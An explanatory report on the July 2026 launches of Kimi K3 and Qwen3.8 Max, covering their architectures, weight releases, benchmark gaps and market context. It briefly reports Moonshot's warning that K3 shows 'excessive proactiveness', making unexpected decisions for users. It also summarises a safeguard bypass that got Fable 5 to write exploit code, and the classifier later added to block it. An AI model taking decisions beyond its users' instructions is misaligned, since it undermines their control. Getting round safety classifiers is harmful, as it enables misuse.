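# Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max preview and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, July 2026

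## What led up to the two launches?

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max are Chinese large language models, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots and coding assistants. Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. On July 19 the technology group Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen3.8 Max and ranked it second, behind Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic. Alibaba's shares rose the next day. After the launches, it was still unclear whether that ranking was right, whether people could use the Chinese models for free, and whether the United States had lost its lead in AI.

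### Parameters, tokens and open weights

A language model handles text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. It uses the tokens so far to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process. Parameters are the numbers in that calculation. During training, the developer's computers adjust them repeatedly to improve the predictions. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and both Chinese companies advertised it, at 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 and 2.4 trillion for Qwen3.8 Max.

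More parameters generally help, but the count is only a loose guide to quality. Training data and methods also matter, and a mixture-of-experts model (a common design for very large models) uses only a minority of its parameters for any given token. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a launch article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic has not disclosed Fable 5's parameter count, so no one outside Anthropic can compare it with K3's. The record in the title of the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) therefore applies only to open models.

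Businesses mostly use a model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to a server that hosts the model and gets an answer back, and the host charges them by the token. A model is closed if it is available only through servers run by its maker or a partner. Its maker can change it, reprice it or switch it off.

In practice, "weights" means the same thing as parameters. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the file that contains them, so other people can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it under the maker's licence. But at one byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip holds in memory. Companies that want to host open models often need more technical skill and have to rent chips from a cloud provider, as Gordon noted in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*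 (2026).

Open source is a stricter standard. In 2024, the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the term, adopted a definition that requires an open-source AI system to come with its training code and enough information about its training data for a skilled person to build something equivalent. The licence must also let anyone use the system for any purpose. Companies and reporters often ignore the distinction. Moonshot called K3 open-source in its press release, while Reuters called it "open-weight" in *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), published in The Straits Times. K3 was strictly neither on launch day, since Moonshot did not publish the weights until July 27.

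### Alibaba, Moonshot and a shared interest

Alibaba was founded in 1999 and is best known for online shopping. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts revenue for the year to March 31, 2026 at 1.02 trillion yuan (US$148 billion), more than half of it from e-commerce in China. Alibaba is also China's largest provider of public cloud services, renting out computing power and software over the internet. The cloud business brought in 158 billion yuan, 34% more than the year before, and AI-related products made up 30% of its revenue from outside customers in the last quarter. This growth has been expensive. Group-wide spending on property and equipment rose from 84 billion to 122 billion yuan, and free cash flow fell from 74 billion yuan to minus 47 billion.

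Qwen is Alibaba's family of AI models and, since November 2025, also the name of its consumer assistant app. Earlier generations had made Qwen one of the best-known names in open-weight AI, but Alibaba had kept the weights of its top-tier models to itself since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, another DeepLearning.AI article. The closed models included Qwen3.7-Max, the flagship of May 2026, and the earlier Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus. People could still download smaller, less capable models, such as Qwen3.6-27B. Alibaba also did not disclose Qwen3.7-Max's parameter count, so publishing a figure for its successor was a change.

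The same article links the turn towards closed models to a change of leadership in the Qwen team and a wish to earn money from the best models. This is an inference, but it is consistent with Alibaba's decision to start charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code. Qwen3.7-Max was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single score that an independent evaluator compiles from several tests. It ranked fifth or seventh overall, depending on which settings of the rival models one counts, behind leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

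Moonshot is far younger and smaller than Alibaba. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023, after doing research at Google and Meta and teaching at Tsinghua University, according to *Moonshot AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Kimi is the name of both its chatbot and its models. When Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, at a valuation of more than $20 billion, its financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue at just over $200 million, about three days' revenue for Alibaba's cloud division.

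Moonshot's models already had users in Silicon Valley before K3. According to Gordon, the coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, the delivery company DoorDash gave "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, and the AI lab Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for a model of its own. Open weights make such uses easier because a customer can adapt the model without asking its maker.

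Alibaba competes with Moonshot and also owns part of it. It led a $1 billion funding round in February 2024, and its filings for the fiscal year ending that March show that it invested about $800 million for a stake of around 36%. Chen (2026) repeated that figure in *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba's strategic investments are paying off* (South China Morning Post, July 28, 2026) and added that Alibaba had joined several later rounds for undisclosed sums. Alibaba has also backed Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China) and MiniMax, which both build models that compete with Qwen.

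The 36% figure is over two years old, and Alibaba's stake has probably shrunk since. When a company sells new shares, existing owners' percentages fall unless they buy enough to keep up. Sacra lists four more rounds between the February 2024 deal and the end of July 2026, the last for $3.5 billion at a reported valuation of $35 billion. On those figures, an investor who started with 36% and bought nothing more would have ended up with about 23% or 24%. Alibaba did buy more, so its stake seems most likely to be between that and 36%, but this is a rough calculation, not a disclosed figure. A stock-market prospectus would normally name the large shareholders, but Moonshot's September 2026 application to list in Hong Kong was confidential, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026).

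### The American models they were chasing

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and it immediately ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 is the public version and has much stronger safeguards against misuse.

Three days later, on June 12, the US government issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it complied by disabling both models for all customers. The Reuters report on K3 says the US government withdrew Fable 5, which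 is not quite accurate, because the government ordered a partial ban and Anthropic extended it to everyone.

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its test was specific. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days.

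Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in the Amazon report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. This handover is the "fallback" that appears in later comparisons with Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A person who tested Fable 5 on programming tasks in mid-July could therefore have received some answers from Opus 4.8.

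OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a slower start for a related reason. OpenAI announced a preview of what it called "our strongest model yet", but at first only selected partners could use it. The US government had asked for that limit, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the norm. General release came in the second week of July. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*, described a family of three, with Sol as the flagship above the cheaper Terra and Luna. Sol scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, which Techzine judged a big step forward but not enough to match Fable 5.

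When Moonshot and Alibaba chose which models to compare theirs against, Fable 5 had been back for barely two weeks and GPT-5.6 Sol had been public for about one. Customers outside the United States had also seen in June how quickly they could lose access to an American model. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, concluded that other countries now had a strong incentive to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers.

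### Why investors were already nervous

Chinese AI releases had moved markets before. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American reasoning model of the day. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of the final training run for the model R1 was built on at less than $6 million. On January 27, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Investors feared that American technology companies had been overspending on chips if good models needed so few. By that summer Nvidia was worth more than before the drop, but reporters and traders kept using the episode to interpret new releases whenever a strong Chinese model appeared.

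Cost was part of the template because Washington had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company could not afford "to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. Western analysts had generally put Chinese models at least six months behind American ones, but that view was already shifting by July, after GLM-5.2 from Z.ai scored close to the top American closed models on benchmarks. According to Gordon, analysts still did not expect a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027.

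The two announcements then came within four days. The World AI Conference, China's main AI summit, was under way in Shanghai by July 17, and Alibaba timed its preview to fall during it, as Feng reported in *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Reuters dates the K3 launch to July 17, while Gordon, Feng and the Beijing city government all date it to July 16. Feng and the city government were writing in China, so the time difference with America does not fully explain the gap, and July 16 has the better support.

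Both companies announced their models before releasing the weights. Nobody could download Kimi K3 for the first 11 days after its launch, and for 15 days Qwen3.8 Max existed only as a preview that Alibaba could still change.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 (July 17 in some reports) |
| July 17 | The World AI Conference is under way in Shanghai |
| July 19 | Alibaba opens the preview of Qwen3.8 Max |
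| July 27 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 |
| August 3 | Alibaba puts Qwen3.8 Max on general release |
| Mid-August | Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3.8 Max |

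## How is Kimi K3 built, and what did Moonshot release?

Kimi K3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It turns each token into a vector (a list of 7,168 numbers) and passes that vector through 93 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other part processes each token by itself. Moonshot changed both parts, as well as how layers pass results to later layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post of July 16, named the main components, and a 47-page technical report followed on July 27.

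### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary "dense" transformer, the part that processes tokens one by one is a single large network, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs. The experts specialise during training, without anyone assigning them subjects such as law or chemistry.

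All but one of K3's layers work this way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 896 experts in each layer, of which the router picks 16 for each token, plus two shared experts that process every token. About 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters (3.7%) are active for each token. That is higher than the 1.8% of routed experts in use because the attention parts and shared experts always run.

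An expert of this type has three matrices, each 3,584 by 3,072 according to the card, so it has about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the selectable experts total about 2.72 trillion parameters, or roughly 98% of the model. Only about 49 billion of these are active at once, a little less than half of all active parameters.

With this arrangement, the amount of calculation per token depends mainly on the active parameters, while the memory needed depends on all of them. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on K3's predecessor, gives 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, or 3.2%. Moonshot's statement that K3 is sparser than K2 is therefore true of the share of experts used (K2 used 8 of 384) but not of the share of parameters that are active.

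K3's version of the design is called Stable LatentMoE. It builds on *LatentMoE* (2026), a January paper on getting the most accuracy per calculation and per parameter. The layer compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the selected experts, then expands their combined output back to full width. The shared experts still work at full width, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a technical profile of the model. Halving the width roughly halves the size of each expert and halves the data that chips have to send one another when the experts are spread over many machines, so a developer can use more experts.

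The "Stable" part refers to additions that keep training under control at this scale. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* lists extra normalization, a capped activation function and a method called Quantile Balancing. The first two stop numbers from growing out of control through a long chain of multiplications. Quantile Balancing addresses uneven use of the experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. With a perfectly even load, each expert would get one token in 56.

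DeepSeek's earlier V3 model balanced the load across experts by moving each expert's score up or down in fixed steps. K3 calculates the adjustment directly from the distribution of scores, according to genaiassembling's newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. This lets it respond faster when the load changes and leaves no step size to tune.

### Kimi Delta Attention

For every token, an ordinary attention layer calculates three vectors: a key, a value and a query. The key works like a label, and the value is the content filed under it. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. It has to keep every key and value, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

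Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces this growing store with a matrix of fixed size, called the state. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced it about nine months before K3, in a Moonshot model with 48 billion parameters. At each token, the layer updates the state and then reads from it. In the notation of *Kimi 线性* (2026), a Chinese translation of that paper, the rule is:

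$$S_t = \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

- $t$ is the token's position in the text.
- $S_t$ is the state after token $t$, and $S_{t-1}$ is the state before it. Both are matrices of 128 by 128 numbers.
- $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the token's key, value and query, each a column of 128 numbers.
- $\alpha_t$ holds 128 decay factors between 0 and 1. $\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ puts them on the diagonal of a matrix, so that each one shrinks one row of the state.
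- $\beta_t$ is a single number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the correction.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.
- $\top$ turns a column into a row, or flips a matrix in the same way.
- $o_t$ is the output.

The layer calculates the key, value, query and both kinds of factor afresh for each token. The rule is easier to follow after a little rearranging. Write $S'$ for the decayed old state, $\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)S_{t-1}$. Then:

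$$S_t = S' + \beta_t k_t \left(v_t - S'^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}$$

The layer first fades the old state. It then looks up the faded state's value for the new key, $S'^{\top}k_t$, and subtracts it from the correct value, $v_t$. "Delta" refers to this difference. The layer adds a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference back into the state. For example, if the lookup gives 3, the correct value is 5, and $\beta_t$ is 0.5, the updated state returns 4 for that key. The result is exactly 4 because the layer scales all keys to length 1.

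Earlier designs had only some of these steps. Plain linear attention added each new key and value to the state, so old entries piled up and interfered with new ones. DeltaNet added the correction, and Gated DeltaNet added a single decay factor for the whole state. KDA uses a separate decay factor for each row, so it can preserve some features of the text while quickly dropping others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA is still limited because one number, $\beta_t$, controls the strength of the whole correction.

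KDA saves memory only on long texts. Each KDA layer in K3 has 96 heads (copies of the mechanism that run side by side), and its state holds about 1.6 million numbers however long the text is. K3's full-attention layers use a compressed format that stores a little over 500 numbers per token, according to SemiAnalysis's description of the released configuration. A full-attention layer therefore uses less memory than a KDA layer until the text reaches roughly 3,000 tokens. At K3's limit of about a million tokens, the full-attention layer uses more than 300 times as much.

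But a state of fixed size cannot hold a million tokens exactly. If a program defines a function on its first page and calls it hundreds of pages later, the text in between may have overwritten the details. A full-attention layer can look up the original tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore mixed the two kinds of layer and tested several ratios on a small model. The table reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better.

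| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity on training text | Perplexity on separate test text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

A three-to-one ratio did best, but a one-to-one ratio did almost as well on the test text. The main argument against one to one was that it is less efficient, since it needs twice as many full-attention layers. The test model was much smaller than K3, with about 650 million active parameters.

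Moonshot nevertheless kept the ratio. K3 uses full attention in every fourth layer up to layer 92 and in the last layer, 93, for a total of 24 full-attention layers and 69 KDA layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models access earlier text, found the same pattern in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model 58 times smaller than K3. Only the full-attention layers store data for each token, so the part of the memory that grows with the text is 74% smaller than it would be if every layer used full attention.

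KDA also makes long texts faster to process. At a length of a million tokens, Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds per token, against 11.48 for a comparable full-attention model, which is 6.3 times as fast. Most of that gain comes from using the freed memory to serve more requests at once. For a single request, *Kimi Linear* reports a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Moonshot repeated "up to 6.3×" when it launched K3, but that figure describes a busy server rather than one person's waiting time.

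Unlike the earlier model, K3 limits how much a row can fade at one token. The decay factor cannot fall below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. The limit matters because the training software processes tokens in small groups and divides by the accumulated decay. If the decay is very strong, the division produces numbers too large for the fast, low-precision format used on AI chips. With the limit, the largest possible result over a group of 16 tokens is $e^{80}$, which fits. This lets all of the calculation run on the chips' fastest units, according to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on the technical report.

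K3 also doesn't use position labels. Most language models label each token with its place in the text, and developers often have to adjust those labels before a model can handle longer inputs. K3 instead gets the order of tokens from KDA, because older entries have faded more. Raschka, an AI researcher, wrote in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) that K3 was the first frontier-level model he knew of to drop the labels everywhere.

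### Attention Residuals

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer takes as its input. Every earlier layer's output has equal weight in that total. By the ninetieth layer, the total contains so many outputs that an early one may be hard to recover.

Attention Residuals let each layer weight the earlier outputs differently. *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

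$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} w_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad w_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\left(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\right)}$$

Here $a_l$ is the input to layer $l$, $v_0$ is the token's starting vector, and each later $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$. The weight $w_{l,i}$ is the share that layer $l$ takes from $v_i$, and the weights add up to 1. RMSNorm rescales each $v_i$ to a standard size, so that it does not get a high weight just for being large. Each layer has its own vector $q_l$, which is fixed after training, but the weights still vary from token to token because the layer outputs do.

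Keeping the output of every layer would take a lot of memory, so K3 uses a version that needs less. It divides the 93 layers into seven blocks of 12 and a last block of nine, and adds up the outputs within each block in the usual way. Each layer then selects from the starting vector, the totals of the finished blocks and the running total of its own block. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) found that the released model selects from at most nine vectors, and does so twice in nearly every layer, once before the attention part and once before the experts. In K3, layer 90 can read layer 1's output only as part of the combined total for layers 1 to 12. The newsletter article by genaiassembling gives the example of layer 90 reading layer 1's raw output, which would be possible in the full version but not in K3.

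Moonshot says the method raises training efficiency by about 25% for less than 2% extra cost. Other developers have since adopted it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report on a much smaller model, describes using the block version with shorter blocks. This shows that a developer with no stake in Moonshot's claim thought the method worth including, though it does not confirm the 25% figure.

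### Training for long tasks

Much of K3's skill at long tasks comes from its later training. According to Diogenes, Moonshot first lengthened the training texts in four stages, from 8,000 tokens to a million. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. This produced nine specialist models, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot then trained a single model to reproduce the skills of all nine, a form of distillation.

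In agentic training, the model needs somewhere to run programs and make mistakes safely. Moonshot used small virtual machines for this, creating 51.2 million of them during training and testing. It could save a machine's state in 133 milliseconds and restore it in 49, so a long task could stop and resume.

### The 2.5-fold efficiency claim

In its launch post, Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2 but does not explain how it measured this. The DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes scaling efficiency as how much a model improves for a given amount of training compute.

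The Kimi Linear paper shows how developers usually make such a comparison. The team trained models of five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, and fitted curves that relate training compute, $C$, to prediction error, $L$:

$$L_{\text{full attention}} = 2.3092\,C^{-0.0536}, \qquad L_{\text{Kimi Linear}} = 2.2879\,C^{-0.0527}$$

According to the paper, the full-attention model would need about 1.16 times as much compute to reach the same error. By these formulas, that ratio falls from 1.19 when $C$ is 1 to 1.14 when $C$ is 10 (in petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation). The efficiency gain seen in small models may therefore shrink in a model as large as K3.

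On the same measure, a gain of 2.5 times would mean that the K2 recipe needed 2.5 times as much compute to match K3's. The two new mechanisms probably account for less than half of that. If the 1.16 for KDA and the 1.25 for Attention Residuals both held at K3's scale and multiplied, they would give about 1.45. The remaining factor of 1.7 would have to come from the new expert design and from better training methods and data. This estimate is rough, but Moonshot also credits "refined training and data recipes". The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) overstates the result by attributing the whole gain to the architecture and describing it as 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute.

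The figure also doesn't mean that K3 is cheap to train or run. K3 activates more than three times as many parameters per token as K2, so training it on the same amount of text would take roughly three times the compute. The comparison is with Moonshot's own model from a year earlier, so it doesn't show how efficiently Anthropic or OpenAI train their models.

### What came out on July 16 and July 27

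On July 16, people could use K3 only on Moonshot's servers, through the Kimi website and apps, the coding tool Kimi Code, or the paid API. At first, it ran only at its highest reasoning effort. Moonshot had not yet disclosed the number of active parameters, the training methods or the licence, so outsiders could not tell what running K3 themselves would involve.

Moonshot warned of some weaknesses in its launch post. K3 can become unstable if another program fails to send back K3's earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 halfway through a session with a different model. Moonshot also reported "excessive proactiveness". K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, because its training emphasized long and difficult tasks. Moonshot advised giving it explicit limits.

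The release on July 27 included:

- the full weights, under Moonshot's own Kimi K3 License
- the technical report, with the architecture, training methods and test results
- FlashKDA, fast code for running KDA on AI chips
- MoonEP, a library that spreads the experts evenly over many chips during training
- AgentENV, the system of virtual machines used in agentic training
- MiniTriton and nano-kpu, two engineering projects that K3 itself wrote and that Moonshot labels as demonstrations.

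The supporting code has more permissive licences than the weights. Diogenes counted six code repositories, all under standard MIT or Apache 2.0 licences. This code may be as useful to other AI developers as the model is, since they can build KDA into their own systems without writing the difficult parts themselves. Moonshot did not release the training data, so outsiders can run, study and adapt K3 but cannot reproduce it from scratch.

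### How much memory K3 needs

Most of the weights Moonshot published are in a 4-bit format. At half a byte each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. Rounding weights this coarsely after training can make a model worse, so Moonshot included the rounding in the later stages of training to let the model adjust.

The real total is somewhat higher. The 4-bit format also stores a scale factor for every 32 numbers, which raises the average to about 4.25 bits per number. SemiAnalysis notes that the attention parts, the shared experts and a few other components are not in 4-bit form. If those roughly 57 billion parameters take two bytes each, the weights total nearly 1.6 terabytes, about 50 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes.

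Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill five and part of a sixth. The server also needs memory for the text it is processing. To serve many users efficiently, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections between them. Fewer chips can run the model, but even the minimum is far more hardware than a home computer has.

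## What did Alibaba preview on July 19, and what did it leave out?

Alibaba's Qwen team announced Qwen3.8 in a post on X on Sunday, July 19, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The team said the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, ranked it "second only to Fable 5" and promised open weights "soon". Subscribers could try an early version, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, the same day.

Unlike Qwen3.7-Max, the text-only flagship from May, Qwen3.8 Max also takes images, video and documents. Lead developer Shuai Bai called it the team's first multimodal model with over a trillion parameters, according to *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*, Alibaba expected the model to beat Qwen3.7-Max, especially at coding and office work, but gave no figures.

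Alibaba offered the preview at a tenth of the usual price through its Token Plan subscription and two agent tools, Qoder and QoderWork. Token Plan covers interactive use in supported coding and agent tools and is not a general API for other software, according to *Qwen3.8 Max Released* (Jacey, 2026), written for EvoLink, a company that resells access to models. That probably made the preview awkward for outside evaluators to test, since they usually send a model thousands of questions automatically. Alibaba did not offer an ordinary API until the general release on August 3.

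### What was missing

SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it's second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026) noted that the announcement had no benchmark scores, active-parameter count or model card (a document that describes a model's design, test results and limits). Alibaba also gave no licence terms or release date for the weights. It supplied all the missing information within 24 days.

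| Missing on July 19 | What outsiders could not tell | When Alibaba supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | How the model compared with rivals or with Qwen3.7-Max | August 3 |
| Active parameters | How much calculation each token takes | August 3 |
| A date for the weights | When they could run the model themselves | August 3 ("next week") |
| Model card | How many layers and experts the model has | August 12, with the weights |
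| Licence | Who could use the weights, and on what terms | August 12, with the weights |

The preview documentation did list a one-million-token context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), according to Jacey.

K3 had also launched without an active-parameter count or a licence, so those two omissions were not unusual that week.

The missing scores stood out more because Alibaba had published a full set for Qwen3.7-Max in May. They included 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. (That figure is hard to compare with later ones. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a DeepLearning.AI article from August, gives the same model 47, probably because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime.)

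The word "preview" does not explain the missing results either. In April, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* introduced a model that the company described as "still under active development", and that post included a chart comparing its results with those of rival models. It reported gains over Qwen3.6-Plus of 9.9 points on SkillsBench and 3.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and first place on six coding benchmarks. Two of the six have "Qwen" in their names, so the selection was hardly neutral, but outsiders could at least try to repeat the public tests. In July, Alibaba did not say whether it had yet to finish testing Qwen3.8 or had chosen to withhold the results.

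### A model that kept changing

Alibaba's Chinese announcement was more cautious than the English one. It described the new model as "possibly" the most powerful apart from Fable 5 and as improving daily. On the evening of July 21, the Qwen team put a newer version online and said it was better at front-end work (the visible part of websites). The team described Qwen3.8 as "still evolving every day" and asked users for criticism, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *阿里千问 Qwen3.8-Max-Preview 最新版本已上线，前端表现获提升* (2026). One dated update in two days doesn't establish that Alibaba changed the model every day.

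Even one change is a problem for testers. Software calls a hosted model by name, and the host decides which weights to run under that name. Alibaba changed the model but kept the name Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, so someone who tested the preview on July 20 tested a different model from someone who tested it on July 22, perhaps without knowing it.

Language models also give varying answers to the same question, so careful evaluators repeat a test and average the results. For its August score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line, Alibaba averaged ten runs. If a host replaced the model after the fifth run, the average wouldn't be accurate for either version. A second team that scored three points lower couldn't tell whether the cause was chance, different settings or an update.

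Nobody can settle such disagreements now, because requests for the old preview name go to the finished model, as Hanks noted in *Qwen3.8 Max*, a review for the coding-tool company Verdent. A July result may have been accurate for the version tested, but nobody outside Alibaba can rerun the test on that version.

A host can avoid this by giving each version a dated name and keeping the old ones available. Alibaba used a dated name for a later version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902. According to TechNode, the extra training behind that update raised the model's score on a public front-end coding leaderboard by 22 points, moving it into first place. The July updates may have been smaller, but a model's ranking can depend on which version a tester got.

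### Did Alibaba hurry the launch?

The coverage offers opinions about the timing of Alibaba's preview but no inside account. *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Max预览版，编码能力仅次于Fable 5* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese trade site IT168, described a fortnight in which Chinese developers were all scrambling to release models. Besides K3, it mentioned rumours of a full version of DeepSeek V4 and a report that MiniMax was preparing an open model with 2.5 to 3 trillion parameters. It portrayed Alibaba's preview as a warm-up for something bigger, but did not report that Alibaba had brought the launch forward.

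Western outlets went further. Notebookcheck's *Qwen3.8 Max* called the timing "no coincidence", and The Decoder thought Alibaba was probably trying, in part, to disrupt K3's momentum. Until K3's weights came out, interest in the model brought Moonshot customers, and a rival with open weights might draw some of them away. Moonshot had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in June and was preparing to go public, which would make those customers especially valuable. The argument is plausible, but it is an inference from the dates and Moonshot's commercial position. It also leaves out Alibaba's large stake in Moonshot, which gave Alibaba some reason not to hurt the company.

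Alibaba can't have built the model in response to K3. Training a model of this size takes far longer than three days, and the finished version was on sale 15 days after the preview. At most, K3 affected the announcement date. The conference is enough to explain that date, since Alibaba would have wanted something to show there anyway. The missing scores and rapid updates are better evidence of haste, especially compared with Alibaba's April preview. Alibaba most likely announced a nearly finished model a little early, and K3 may have been one reason.

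### The design, and how it resembles K3's

Alibaba (2026) disclosed on August 3 that Qwen3.8-Max activates 95 billion parameters per token, or 4.0% of its total, compared with 3.7% for K3. Most of the other details were in Qwen's model card when the weights came out.

| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active parameters | 104 billion | 95 billion |
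| Layers | 93 | 92 |
| Linear-attention layers | 69 | 69 |
| Full-attention layers | 24 | 23 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 7,168 | 8,192 |
| Selectable experts per layer | 896 | 512 |
| Selected for each token | 16 | 10 |
| Shared experts per layer | 2 | 1 |

Both models repeat a pattern of three linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer. As in K3, this cuts the memory that grows with the text's length by about three-quarters, compared with using full attention in every layer.

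The linear layers differ in how they forget. Qwen uses Gated DeltaNet, the method that Moonshot extended to make Kimi Delta Attention. With the same symbols as in K3's rule, its update is:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a single number, so the whole state fades at the same rate, whereas K3 has a separate factor for each row.

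Long texts also take more memory in Qwen3.8-Max than in K3. Each of Qwen's full-attention layers has four key heads and four value heads of 256 numbers each, or 2,048 numbers per token, while K3's compressed format needs a little over 500. Over all the full-attention layers, Qwen stores nearly four times as much for the same text. *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running language models, reports that a server's memory had room for 25 simultaneous requests when each was limited to about 262,000 tokens, and for 506 when the limit was about 9,000.

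Qwen3.8-Max has fewer, larger experts than K3. K3 halves the width of a token's vector before sending it to the selected experts, but the card lists no such step for Qwen3.8-Max. If each Qwen expert has the usual three 8,192-by-2,048 matrices, it has about 50 million parameters, compared with 33 million for a K3 expert. The selectable experts then total about 2.37 trillion parameters, nearly all of the model, and about 46 billion of those are active for any one token. Most of the other active parameters are in the attention layers.

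K3's Attention Residuals have no counterpart on Qwen's card either. Unlike K3, Qwen also keeps position labels in its full-attention layers.

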